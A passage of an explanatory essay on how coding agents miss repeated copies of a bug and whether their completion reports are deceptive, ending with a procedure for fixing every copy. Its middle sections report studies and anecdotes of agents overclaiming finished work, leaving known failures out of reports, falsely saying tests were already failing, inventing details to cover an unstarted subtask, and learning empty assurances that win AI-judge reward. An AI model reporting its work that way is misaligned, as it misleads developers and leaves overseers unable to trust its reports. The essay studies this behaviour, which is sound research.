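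*Benchmarking Coding Agents for Proactive Bug Fixing without Issue Reports* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the Active-SWE benchmark, tracks which kinds of tools agents used as they worked. Agents given an issue report searched early and then moved quickly to running code, while agents without one spent more turns reading and searching. The timing explanation predicts this difference, but the paper doesn't separate searches for the reported bug from searches for others like it, so the pattern doesn't show how often an agent looked again after its repair.

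### What models notice when someone asks

An informal set of trials suggests that models can recognise a mistake and still not mention it. Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped* describes more than 3,000 trials in which five models wrote short programs for ten common tasks and then reviewed their own code. The tasks made it easy to write code that fails only in real use. In an open-ended review, the models caught these failures 13% of the time. When asked directly about the situation that would cause the failure, they identified the failure every time.

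One program retried failed requests to another service, waiting longer after each attempt. Every client waited the same amount of time, so after an outage all of them could retry at once and overload the service again. In open reviews, Claude Opus 4.6 caught this flaw 4% of the time and Codex 5.3 caught it 63% of the time. When asked what would happen if 1,000 clients used the program at the same time, every model explained the problem and recommended adding a random delay.

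The direct question reveals most of the answer, and the author partly concedes this by saying that anyone would expect a gap. A score of 100% is therefore weak evidence that a model would find the failure by itself. A fairer test would ask the same question about programs without the flaw, because a model that always predicts trouble would also score 100%.

The trials also differ from a search for sibling bugs, because the models were reviewing short programs they had just written and had no codebase to search. The failures they missed depended on how many clients or copies of a program were running. They did much better on mistakes visible in the code itself, and Opus 4.6 caught one of these, involving threads that interfere with each other, 99% of the time. A faulty `||` is also visible in the code, so a model might well notice it in an open review if it was reading the right file.

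For sibling bugs too, a general request for concerns probably doesn't bring out everything a model can recognise. Patel and colleagues found a similar gap in a better-designed study, where agents avoided far more defects after learning what the defect was. The equivalent direct question for siblings is where else the same condition occurs, but to answer it an agent has to search the codebase as well as use what it already knows.

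### How well agents find relevant code

*SWE-Explore* (2026) tests search separately from repair. For each of its 848 issues, an agent receives the issue and the project, then returns a ranked list of the code it considers relevant, up to a fixed number of lines. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines*, general-purpose agents such as Claude Code and Codex usually picked the right files but listed only 14% to 19% of the important lines. Agents were still better at finding files than lines when the model changed.

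This could matter for sibling bugs, which are often in the same file as the reported one. An agent can open the right file, read the part around the reported bug, and never see the same mistake further down. But the important lines in SWE-Explore are the ones successful agents had read before fixing the issue, not bugs, and many of them only provide background.

The 14% to 19% figure probably also understates how much agents read in practice. In a second experiment, the researchers gave a model only part of the important code and asked it to fix the bug. On the easier tasks, repairs mostly failed when the model saw less than half of that code. If agents normally read under a fifth of it, they would rarely fix anything, yet every issue in the benchmark has at least two successful fixes. During a real repair, an agent can keep reading after its first search.

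Plain keyword search did barely better than chance, because words from a bug report, such as "overflow", were often more common in a project's documentation than in its source code. An agent that has finished a repair can search for the faulty line itself, which is a better query. Finding the copies should then be easier than finding the reported bug, at least when they look alike.

*ContextBench* (2026) looks at what happens to code after an agent reads it. Experienced developers marked the code needed to resolve each of 1,136 issues, and the researchers recorded all the code the agents opened. Before submitting a patch, each agent had to declare which code it considered essential. On a subset of 500 issues, these final selections covered from 31% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 61% (GPT-5) of the needed lines.

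Agents often read code they needed and then left it out. This loss is scored from 0, which means the agent kept all the relevant code it found, and higher scores mean it lost more. GPT-5 scored 0.18, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.20, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 both scored about 0.43. These are 2025 models, and the score relies on the agent's own account of what it used, which may be incomplete. A similar loss could easily happen with copies of a bug. An agent looking for the reported null check might read the code for gift orders, which has the same bug, before it knows what the mistake is, and then have no reason to go back.

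More elaborate search software didn't solve the problem. With GPT-5 as the model, a basic harness using ordinary shell commands covered 61% of the needed lines, while four more complex ones covered 46% to 58%. Maple's small gains on multi-hunk bugs suggest the same conclusion. The lack of a special search tool is unlikely to be the main reason an agent misses a sibling that a text search could find.

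ContextBench is a poor guide to repeated bugs in particular. It excludes tasks that only repeat a trivial change across many files, such as renaming a variable. Its record of which code is needed also starts from the developers' patch, so an agent would lose marks for reading a copy of the bug that the developers had missed.

Results from well-known projects may also overstate how well agents search. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) changed how the projects in SWE-bench Verified looked without changing what the code did. The share of issues that agents solved on the first attempt fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The agents also took more actions, and over 80% of the extra actions were for exploring the project and locating code. A company's private codebase is similarly unfamiliar to a model, so agents may find copies of a bug there less easily than in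 a popular open-source library.

### Why a known mistake is easier to find than an unknown one

Agents score lowest in studies where they look for bugs without an example. Li and colleagues gave each agent a list of files that contained at least one known bug and told it to search exhaustively and not stop after the first bug. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fixed all the known bugs in 20.0% of the tasks. On a subset of tasks, it succeeded 59% of the time with the original issue report and 26% without it.

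Looking for sibling bugs should be easier than an open audit. The agent already knows what counts as a bug, so it doesn't have to work out what every function is supposed to do. A query can reduce thousands of files to a few dozen lines. The agent can compare each match with the mistake it has just corrected, and the repair is often the same. It can also stop once it has checked every match, whereas in an open audit there is always another function that might be wrong.

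However, the issue reports used in the comparison described the bug that the agent had to fix. An agent given a known sibling knows what to look for but not where. The increase from 26% to 59% therefore shows that a description helps a lot, but not how well an agent would find copies.

Giving a model more code to look through can also lower its success rate. Li and colleagues tested the model GLM-5.2 with lists of files of different lengths. It solved 15% of the tasks when the list contained only the files the developers had changed, 10% with 20 more files, and 2.5% with every source file in the project. In a separate test on two projects with ten known bugs each, the same model fixed none when it reviewed a whole project at once. When it worked through the files a few at a time, it fixed two bugs in one project and one in the other.

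The benchmark also has harder tasks with at least two known bugs, and agents almost never fixed them all. Kimi-K2.6 solved 13.8% of the simpler tasks but only 1.2% of the harder ones. The researchers say that models tend to fix such bugs incompletely, which sounds like stopping after the first. But if a model has a 13.8% chance of fixing each of two unrelated bugs, it will fix both only about 1.9% of the time:

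```
0.138 × 0.138 ≈ 0.019
```

Most of the drop could therefore come from each bug being hard to find.

#### What happens when an agent has to keep going

*PROBE* gives stronger evidence that agents stop long before they run out of bugs. The benchmark contains 2,457 bugs in 20 open-source projects, all of which the maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. *PROBE* compares a single audit of each whole project with many separate sessions that each cover a small set of files:

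| How the agent audited the projects | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| One session for the whole project | 0.6% of known bugs, 86 reports | 0.9%, 65 reports |
| Separate sessions with a minimal prompt | 5.3%, 1,656 reports | 5.8%, 1,826 reports |
| Separate sessions with detailed instructions and background | 7.9%, 3,472 reports | 7.6%, 2,774 reports |

In single sessions, the agents reported three or four bugs per project and then finished. The same models reported about 20 to 30 times as many when the harness had them read the code in small parts, even though the prompt did little more than list the files to read. Most of the additional reports were probably real bugs. Across nine models, a panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of the sampled reports that matched no known bug, and a person who checked some of these verdicts mostly agreed.

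The agents' default behaviour clearly understated their ability. The result also suggests that how the harness divides the work can matter more than how the request is worded. However, the separate sessions with a minimal prompt cost about five times as much for Claude Sonnet 5 and 18 times as much for GPT-5.6 Luna.

PROBE measures whether agents find the particular bugs that maintainers later chose to fix, and agents tend to find different ones. Its best result, 20.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, therefore doesn't mean that the model would miss four out of five sibling bugs.

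The differences between the agents' reports and the maintainers' fixes suggest that agents are better at noticing wrong code than missing code. Wrong calculations and comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' reports on average but 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Missing branches for kinds of input the program should support made up 7.7% of the reports and 18.0% of the fixes. Missing checks are already the hardest siblings to search for, and they may also be the ones agents are least likely to notice while reading.

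### Whether the same search finds the same bugs twice

An agent that searches may still get different results each time. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) had five Claude configurations look for security flaws in ten small JavaScript applications, five times each, and compared the results with those of Snyk Code, a scanner that follows fixed rules. Snyk sells the scanner and employs the researchers. The scanner's own output also served as the answer key, so its perfect score means only that it gave the same answers every time.

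The figures on repeatability depend less on that answer key. Of 161 distinct reports that came only from the models, 80 appeared in just one of the five identical scans. Three of the five configurations produced nearly all of these one-off reports. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort made only five reports outside the answer key, and none was a one-off. The models were much more consistent on flaws that the scanner had also found, with 134 of 158 such findings appearing in all five scans.

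A repeated finding isn't necessarily correct. In one application, every model reported in every scan that an attacker could insert commands into a database query. The function only printed the query and returned an empty list, so there was no database to attack. In another application, the models made the same kind of report 25 times out of 25, but the researchers thought the models were probably right and the scanner had missed a flaw.

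Tal and colleagues also say that the models found representative examples of a flaw but failed to list the other places where it occurred. This closely resembles missing siblings, but the scores don't show how many places a model found, because it got credit for naming the right type of flaw even if it pointed to the wrong place. In their example application, one type of repeated flaw could let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. The best-scoring model missed this type in every scan, so it can't have found one instance and then stopped looking.

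Results should vary less between runs when an agent searches for copies of a known bug than when it does an open security review, because a text search returns the same matches each time if the code and query stay the same. But the agent may choose a different query or judge a match differently, so a second run can find copies that the first one missed. In PROBE, the model Muse Spark 1.3 found 15.9% of the known bugs in an average run and 26.7% across five runs combined.

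### Is asking enough?

Agents sometimes look for copies without being prompted. Many of the AI-written patches for Apache InLong added the missing permission check to `forceDelete`, which nobody had mentioned. But the CNCF runs and the short PROBE audits are evidence that agents often stop while there is more to find and they still have the means to find it. How often this happens after a bug fix is unknown, because none of these studies counted the searches agents made after a repair.

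Telling agents in general terms to be thorough doesn't seem to be enough. Li and colleagues told their agents not to stop at the first bug, and the agents still missed most of the known ones. In the Kubernetes experiment, requiring the agent to use the retrieval tool led to a better repair for one bug, but the agent that missed the second sorting function had the same requirement, so an agent told to search can still choose too narrow a query.

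A request that names the mistake and asks for every place it occurs should work better, because it specifies what to look for and when the search is complete. It also counters the tendency to read requests literally, which Anthropic describes. The evidence is indirect, since no study covered here compared such a request with an ordinary one on bugs known to have copies elsewhere in the codebase. The agent still chooses the search query and checks the matches, so the user needs to know what it searched for.

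Researchers could test the default directly with records they already collect. ContextBench logs the code an agent reads at each step. For bugs with known siblings, the same kind of log would show whether the agent searched again after its first edit, whether the query could have matched the siblings, and whether the agent opened them. An agent that never searched again would need a different remedy from one that found the siblings but didn't fix them.

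## Whether reporting the task complete is deception

Suppose an agent fixes the online shop's faulty null check for ordinary orders but leaves the same mistake in the code for gift orders. It could truthfully report "I fixed the null check in this file", but if it reports "The bug is fixed", the developer will probably believe that the shop has stopped crashing.

The second message is false if "the bug" means the mistake wherever it occurs. If it means only the crash she reported, the message is true but still leaves her with a false impression. Her request was ambiguous in the same way, so an agent that took it to cover only the crash may just be using "the bug" in that sense when it reports.

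A completion report also makes claims about the agent's own work, sometimes implicitly. "No other code has this mistake" is a claim about the shop's code, but readers will assume that the agent searched. The agent may know nothing about files it never opened, but it does have a record of its searches in its prompt.

### Lying, misleading and deceiving

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of a lie has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Fallis, in *Lying and Deception* (2010), notes that several philosophers now reject the last condition. On their view, a frightened witness who gives false testimony is lying even if he doesn't want anyone to believe him. Both sides agree that the speaker's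 own belief matters, so an agent that sincerely but wrongly concludes that a bug occurs only once isn't lying when it reports the task complete.

A speaker can also mislead with a true statement. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She truthfully answers that he has been ill for two weeks, but she went out with him the night before. "I fixed the null check in this file" would mislead in the same way if the developer had asked whether the whole shop was now safe and the agent knew that it wasn't.

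Silence can deceive, but it isn't a lie on the standard definition because it contains no statement. Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (1986) describes a different fault, indifference to the truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while Frankfurt's bullshitter says whatever suits the moment without caring whether it is true. An agent that ended every task with "All issues resolved", whatever it had done, would be close to Frankfurt's bullshitter.

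Deception is broader than lying, but it requires that someone end up with a false belief. If the developer distrusts a false report and finds the gift-order bug herself, the agent may have lied to her but it hasn't deceived her. Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* defines deception roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. Other philosophers, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, think people can deceive without meaning to.

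Two recent studies of coding agents define their terms without reference to intent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming as asserting, in the final response, an action or a level of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider term, unfaithful reporting, for false or unsupported claims about an agent's own actions and results. An unsupported claim can still be true. An agent that reports no other copies of a bug without having searched for them will often be right, since most bugs have none.

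| Account | What counts | Needs intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional definition of deception | Causing a false belief that the deceiver believes to be false | Yes |
| Wider version from Carson | Causing a false belief that the deceiver doesn't believe to be true | Yes |
| Chisholm and Feehan's version | Causing or allowing a false belief, or keeping someone ignorant of a truth | No |
| Overclaiming, from Smyth and colleagues | Reporting work that the agent's own record contradicts | No |
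| Unfaithful reporting, from Yang and colleagues | Making false or unsupported claims about the work | No |

Chisholm and Feehan's account of deception is too broad to be much use here. Under it, an agent that fixed one null check and accurately reported that single fix would count as deceiving any developer who went on believing the rest of the shop's code was safe. The last two accounts are more practical because someone can apply them by comparing the agent's message with its log. But they are standards for reports, and an agent can break them through carelessness.

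### Four reports on the same repair

In each of these cases, the gift-order bug exists, the agent has fixed only the check for ordinary orders, and the developer believes what she reads.

| What the agent did | Closing message | Is it a lie? | Is it deception, if deception needs intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never searched | "I fixed the null check for ordinary orders." | No | No |
| Never searched | "Every copy of this mistake is fixed." | Disputed | Disputed |
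| Saw the gift-order bug | "I fixed the null check for ordinary orders." | No | Yes, if it kept quiet so that she would think the shop was safe |
| Saw the gift-order bug | "No other code has this mistake." | Yes, if it recognised the bug and meant her to believe the message | Yes, on the same conditions |

An agent that never searched for other instances of the bug and reports only the fix it made has told the truth. Its report would be better if it also said that the agent hadn't checked the rest of the project, but omitting this isn't dishonest unless the agent is trying to create a false impression.

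If an agent never searched for other copies of a bug but reports that every copy is fixed, its report is unfaithful by Yang and colleagues' standard, because nothing in the record supports it. If the report also said that the agent had searched, it would be an overclaim too. Whether the report is a lie depends on how to treat a speaker who has no view on whether the claim is true.

An agent that saw the second bug and left it out of its report has made the same true statement as the first agent, so a reader couldn't tell from the messages which one had seen the bug. The omission isn't an attempt to deceive if the agent was following a standing instruction to keep its report short or mention only severe problems, or if it wrongly judged that the gift-order check only looked like the same bug.

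The denial, which looks worst, is a lie only if the agent recognised the gift-order line as the same mistake. The agent may have "seen" the line only as the 47th of 60 search results and never examined it, in which case the denial would be careless.

All this assumes that a language model can have beliefs and intentions, which many people doubt. A modest sense of both words is enough here, and researchers can test for it without settling whether the model has a mind. In this sense, an agent believes that the gift-order check is faulty if it holds that information and uses it, for instance to answer a question correctly. It intends to hide the bug if it adjusts its messages in whatever way keeps the developer from finding out.

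### Whether an agent can deceive about code it never read

An agent that never searched for other copies of the bug has an obvious defence against the charge of deception. To deceive the developer, it would have to make her believe something that it believes is false. Without a search, it has no view on whether other copies exist, so it doesn't believe that "every copy is fixed" is false. On this argument, its report can be wrong but not deceptive.

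The argument holds under the traditional definition, but that definition handles reckless assertion poorly. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael has no belief about the condition of a bridge but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, and it turns out to be dangerous. On Carson's wider definition, he has deceived her. Seana Shiffrin goes further and counts an unqualified assertion as a lie if the speaker has no view on whether it is true. The encyclopedia doesn't treat the bridge case as decisive, but the case fits completion reports well because a developer relies on the agent's word on the assumption that the agent has checked.

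Coding agents do make such assertions. In the forum discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay about agents overselling their work, one user complains that several times a week Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code breaks a test and then claims, almost always without having checked, that the test was already failing. But Michael wanted Gertrude to believe him, and an agent that produces a stock phrase out of habit may have no such aim. If so, it is closer to Frankfurt's bullshitter than to Michael.

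The defence also covers only claims about the code. An agent with no view on whether sibling bugs exist still has a record in its context that it ran no search. If it writes "I checked the rest of the project", that record contradicts the message, whether or not a second bug exists. "Every copy is fixed" is harder to classify because it only implies a search.

Another weakness is that the agent may have detected the same bug elsewhere and left it out of its report, since it might have read the gift-order code while looking for the reported bug. The pattern that Wang-Lin and colleagues found in Qwen's internal activity suggests that a model can classify code as faulty without reporting it. But the agent can't have detected a bug in a file from a private codebase that it never opened. Its only grounds for suspicion there would be that mistakes are sometimes repeated, which is a reason to check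 the file but not to believe that it contains this particular bug.

Dishonesty can be defined by function rather than belief. The encyclopedia quotes a definition of lying from D. L. Smith that covers any behaviour whose function is to give others false information or deprive them of true information. If training favoured confident closing messages because graders believed them, the function of those messages would be to make work look finished. An agent could then deceive without having any belief about whether the same bug exists elsewhere.

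There is some evidence that training can produce empty assurances. Yang and colleagues describe a model in the Qwen-AgentWorld project that predicted the output of software tools. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making it more accurate. An assistant called SALMON began adding claims that its own answers were helpful or perfect. But in one test with a GPT-4 model as the judge, persuasive text with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

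This account applies only if a grader reads the message. A reward based on hidden tests depends only on the patch, so an inflated report scores the same as an honest one. Any pressure to look finished would have to come from AI judges, human ratings, or habits the model learned on other kinds of tasks.

### How often agents claim more than they did

Smyth and colleagues directly measured claims of complete work. They gave agents five file-review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service, and asked them to say how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted within each model's context window. A file counted as covered if a tool had returned even one line unique to it. An AI judge compared the agent's report with the list of files the agent had and hadn't covered.

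The twelve models together left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. These are the results for five of the models and for the whole group:

| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
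| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| All twelve | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

When Opus 5 left a gap, it always either admitted the gap or claimed that there wasn't one. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually didn't mention the gap. A study that counted only explicit falsehoods would make Grok look far more honest than Opus, although Opus admitted the gap in a larger share of its incomplete runs.

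The false claims resemble those of an agent that says every copy is fixed without having searched. They are also clearer than most claims about siblings, because an agent that says it read a file it never opened is wrong about its own actions. The no-belief defence doesn't help it, but it may have lost track of what it opened, especially if it gave part of the work to subagents, which are further copies of a model that work on parts of a task.

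False claims of a complete review can hide real problems. Agents that made them missed defects the researchers had planted in the files at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file.

These percentages don't apply to bug fixes. The users in the experiment asked for every file and for an account of what was covered, so the agent had to say something about completeness. A developer who reports one missing null check asks for neither, and the agent may describe only its edit. The study also includes no case comparable to an agent seeing the same bug elsewhere and denying it.

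Yang and colleagues studied real sessions between developers and agents and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 work reports (37%). In one session, a user reported that database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and said this would ensure they existed, but the new routine discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment. The agent had made a real edit and drawn an unjustified conclusion from it, much as an agent might after fixing one copy of a bug. However, the 37% includes any false or unsupported claim about the work, and most of those claims have nothing to do with missed copies of a bug.

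### Greenblatt's account of apparent success

The forum discussion stems from Ryan Greenblatt's essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published in April 2026. Greenblatt describes agents that oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. His experience is mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks that are hard to check, and he expects less of this behaviour in ordinary programming with a person closely involved.

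One of Greenblatt's examples resembles missing an identical bug elsewhere in a codebase. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they exercised hadn't changed. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said no. He then told it to remove the old versions, and it again left some of the work undone without mentioning it.

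This pattern was common. When he asked an agent whether it had completed all its instructions, it would typically say at once that it had not. In another case, an agent ran a script to set up new machines and reported that the task was done, even though the script had printed errors. When he asked about the faulty machines, the agent turned out to know that the script had failed. Seeing a sibling bug and not mentioning it is similar, because in both cases the relevant fact is in the agent's context but missing from its report.

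Greenblatt attributes the behaviour to "apparent-success-seeking", a learned tendency to make work look successful. He thinks it comes from a jumble of habits that earned reward in training, particularly on tasks that graders could not check well. He doesn't think it reflects coherent hidden goals or intentional sabotage, and compares it to motivated reasoning in people. He says he would call a human colleague who behaved this way pathologically dishonest, but warns that the comparison has limits.

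Greenblatt reports never having seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, but one of his examples comes close. His harness let an agent stop only after it had written a sentence promising that it had gone through the whole checklist. Sometimes the agent wrote the sentence when it wasn't true, which Greenblatt calls clearly a lie. The two remarks are compatible if the agent had learned to write the sentence as the way to end a session, without considering what it meant. On the traditional definition, it would then be unclear whether the sentence was a lie.

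Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year. Five months later, Smyth and colleagues reported results on newer models, which still often claimed to have done complete reviews when they hadn't. The tasks were different, so this doesn't refute his forecast, but the problem had not disappeared.

### Replies from laboratory staff and others

A commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* who works at an AI laboratory accepts most of this description but disputes how alarming it is. The commenter thinks current models misrepresent their work out of crude habit, rather than strategically or persistently. The models generally don't deliberately cover up mistakes, and they admit to them when asked directly. That makes the behaviour easier to detect than scheming, in which a model secretly works against its overseers. The commenter adds that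 Greenblatt's examples were more common than they had expected, and that they had probably underestimated how much this matters.

Greenblatt agrees that models generally admit mistakes when asked. But he has seen Opus 4.5 and 4.6 do things that made their mistakes less visible, and he suspects this was partly intentional.

Another commenter similarly distinguishes observable misbehaviour from covert scheming. Their blog post, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), argues that more capable models have also become better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Neither commenter denies that users receive misleading reports.

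Other people attribute the behavior to a lack of ability. One commenter distinguishes an AI that doesn't try hard, because it aims to appear successful, from one that tries hard and makes innocent mistakes. Greenblatt admits that many of his examples could be either. He also thinks that Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5 mainly because its context window was five times as large, which suggests that Opus 4.5 left some tasks incomplete because it ran out of context.

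The user who complained about failing tests describes a case that is hard to classify. Opus 4.6 would write a new version of a function, switch some of the code to it, and declare the job complete while most of the program still used the old version. When more than about 100 places needed changing, the user had never seen it finish or acknowledge that it hadn't. Limited ability could explain the unfinished work, since keeping track of that many places is difficult. But it doesn't fully explain why the agent reported the job complete, because an agent that has lost track could say so.

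An agent that lost track of its work should sometimes report less than it did, for example by saying it hadn't checked a file it had read. Greenblatt says he almost never sees agents express doubt about the quality of their own work. If errors nearly always make the agent's work look better than it was, poor memory can't be the whole cause. But a confident writing style learned from people could produce the same bias without any intent to deceive.

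### What system cards measure

Several system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model, now cover honest reporting of work. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. These categories would cover an agent's false claim that it fixed every copy of a bug, but they might not cover a true report of one fix that leaves out another copy the agent knows about.

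The most serious example, which a commenter in the forum discussion quotes from Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7, involves Claude Mythos Preview. The model had never started a subtask, and the subagent that should have done it was idle. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model invented technical details and said that checking would cause further delay. If the model knew that the subagent was idle, this was an outright denial. Anthropic notes that the incidents in that section came from varying snapshots, which are versions of the model saved at different points in training. The laboratory employee believes that the final version no longer conceals mistakes this way, though they call a related passage in Mythos Preview's own card terrifying.

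Greenblatt doubts that good results on a system card predict much about how a model will behave in his own work. Anthropic also described Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as well behaved, but he found that they often weren't. He suspects that developers improve the behaviour they measure, while the problems move to harder tasks outside their tests. Such tests can easily miss an unreported sibling bug, because whoever scores the report has to know that the bug exists.

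### What would tell the cases apart

The first step is to check the log for the faulty gift-order line. If it never appeared in any tool output, the agent can't have seen it and then hidden it. Smyth and colleagues similarly distinguish touching a file from reading the particular lines that contain a defect. For siblings, the checker also needs to know when the agent read the line. An agent that read it before understanding the reported bug may not have recognised it, but one that searched for the faulty pattern after the repair, got the gift-order line back, and described it as the same mistake clearly did. The checker should also make sure that the harness hadn't replaced that part of the history with a summary before the agent wrote its report.

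Software can do much of this comparison. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that checks each claim in a report against the work that came before it. On 419 reports it scored 93% on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed problems and false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it was just asked to look for unfaithful claims. The detector can show that a report goes beyond the evidence, but not the reason it does.

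The agent's answer to a question about its work is also evidence, but it can depend on the wording. "Which other places did you check?" is better than "Did you miss the one in gift orders?", which tells the agent what it missed. Greenblatt found that asking a model to look for issues could itself lead it to assume that there was one, so researchers should put the same question to agents that did complete the work and count the false confessions. The catalogue of admitted errors that Yang and colleagues compiled can't show how often agents confess, because it includes only cases in which the agent admitted or corrected the claim.

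An honest answer afterwards also doesn't prove that the agent had the fact in mind when it wrote the report, because the question may have prompted it to reread its record. Researchers could copy the session just before the closing message and ask the copy whether any known instances remain unfixed. If the copy names the gift-order bug and the original omits or denies it, ignorance is no longer a plausible explanation. They could also give the log to a fresh model. If it gives the same answer, the answer can be found from the log alone, and the agent's later answer adds no evidence about its motives.

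The most informative test would vary the consequences of admitting that a bug remains. Suppose 200 agents have each found the gift-order bug and described it correctly in their working notes. Half are told that the developer will deal with any remaining copies, and the other half that any remaining copy means they have failed and must start again. If 20 agents in each group leave the bug out of their final reports, forgetfulness or a habit of brevity would explain it. If 20 in the first group and 60 in the second leave it out, the agents are adjusting their reports to the consequences, which is much stronger evidence of intent, or at least of a learned habit that works like it. A third group, told that leaving out a known bug will be penalized, could be used to test whether omissions fall again.

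None of these studies ran that experiment. Smyth and colleagues found omissions without putting any pressure on their agents. Greenblatt noticed that agents given a budget used it as an excuse to stop early, and that Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of context. But those agents were responding to the budget or context that more work would use up, not to a penalty for admitting they had stopped.

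## How to get every copy fixed

An agent should search for copies of a bug before saying it fixed them all. The procedure below suits a mistake repeated in separate pieces of code, like Zhu's money lines. If several crashes come from one faulty line, as in the mruby compiler, the agent should correct that line instead of adding a check at each crash.

1. State the rule that the reported code breaks.
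2. List every candidate before editing anything.
3. Decide whether each candidate breaks the rule.
4. Repair the ones that do.
5. Search again.
6. Report what you searched, what you changed and what you left.

### The procedure on the money bug

Zhu now follows a short version of this. Before he shows the AI a fix, he searches the project himself:

```
grep -r "double.tryParse" lib/
grep -r "double.parse" lib/
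```

He lists every match and then fixes them all in one pass. He doesn't say how well this has worked. To see where it would succeed and fail, suppose 13 places in his project handle money as floating point. The counts in this example are invented.

The rule should describe the mistake and not just the code that contains it. "Don't use `double.tryParse`" would forbid correct code for parcel weights and miss the same mistake made with `double.parse`. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a rule name the code that causes the bug, the handling it needs, the harm of omitting that handling, and any limits on where the rule applies. The paper found that vague rules flag too much, while very detailed ones miss copies that differ slightly. For Zhu's bug, a good rule would be: "Text that holds an amount of money must go through `parseCents`, because floating point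 can lose a cent. Weights, ratings and map coordinates are exempt." Here `parseCents` stands for one of his project's helper functions, which reads the digits without floating point.

The agent then builds its list of candidates, using several kinds of search:

| Search | New candidates | Money bugs | Correct code | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search for the two calls | 14 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
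| Search by code structure | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Following values through the program | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Second search after the repairs | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 13 | 9 | 1 |

The undecided candidate is a small helper function:

```
double readNumber(String text) => double.tryParse(text) ?? 0.0;
```

Whether it causes a money bug depends on who calls it. Following its results leads to five callers, three of which handle money. The search by structure finds calls that `grep` misses because `grep` looks at one line at a time:

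```
final fee = double
    .tryParse(feeField.text);
```

An agent that replaced all 14 text matches without reading them would break correct code in seven places: the five in the table and the two callers that use `readNumber` for something other than money.

The repairs also need care, because Zhu's three original lines respond differently to text that isn't a number. If `parseCents` returns an empty value for such text, these versions keep the old behaviour:

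```
final amount = parseCents(controller.text) ?? 0;
final price = parseCents(priceInput.text);
final currentPrice = parseCents(apiResponse['price'])!;
```

The exclamation mark stops the program with an error if the value is empty. The agent also has to check how later code uses each value. If a later line still multiplies the amount by 100, a price of 19.99 becomes 1,999.00. Three of the four agents in *Beyond Accuracy* made this kind of mistake on a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. They converted some text to a new form at the start of a function but didn't update the comparisons further down. The original test still failed, and other tests began to fail.

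The agent may find new variants as it works. Suppose one of the files it edits also uses `num.parse`, another Dart function that turns "19.99" into a floating-point number. A search for that call finds two more lines, one of which handles money.

Repeating the original text search is a way to check the repairs. If the agent left one money bug alone because another team owns the file, the search should now return seven lines: the five correct ones, the helper, and the bug the agent left. An eighth line would mean the agent missed a repair or added a new copy of the bug.

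The completion report could then read:

> I changed 12 places that handled money as floating point. I left one other unchanged, in `lib/payments/payout.dart`, because the payments team owns that file. I searched `lib/` for `double.parse`, `double.tryParse` and `num.parse`, including calls split across lines, and checked every caller of `readNumber`. Nine other places handle weights, ratings or coordinates and are correct. I did not search the server code.

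This patch has a completeness of 12/13, or 0.92. Fixing only the money bugs from the text search would have given 8/13, or 0.62, and fixing only the reported line would have given 1/13, or 0.08. In a real project, nobody would know the total was 13. For example, these searches would all miss an amount that another service already sends as floating point, because no line parses it. The report therefore describes the search and doesn't state that no copies remain.

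Being this thorough means reading 23 places in the code and reviewing a patch with 12 edits. Most bugs have no copies elsewhere, so an agent can usually stop if a text search finds nothing more, and report what it searched for. The full procedure makes sense once that search finds a second copy, or when missing a copy would cause serious problems.

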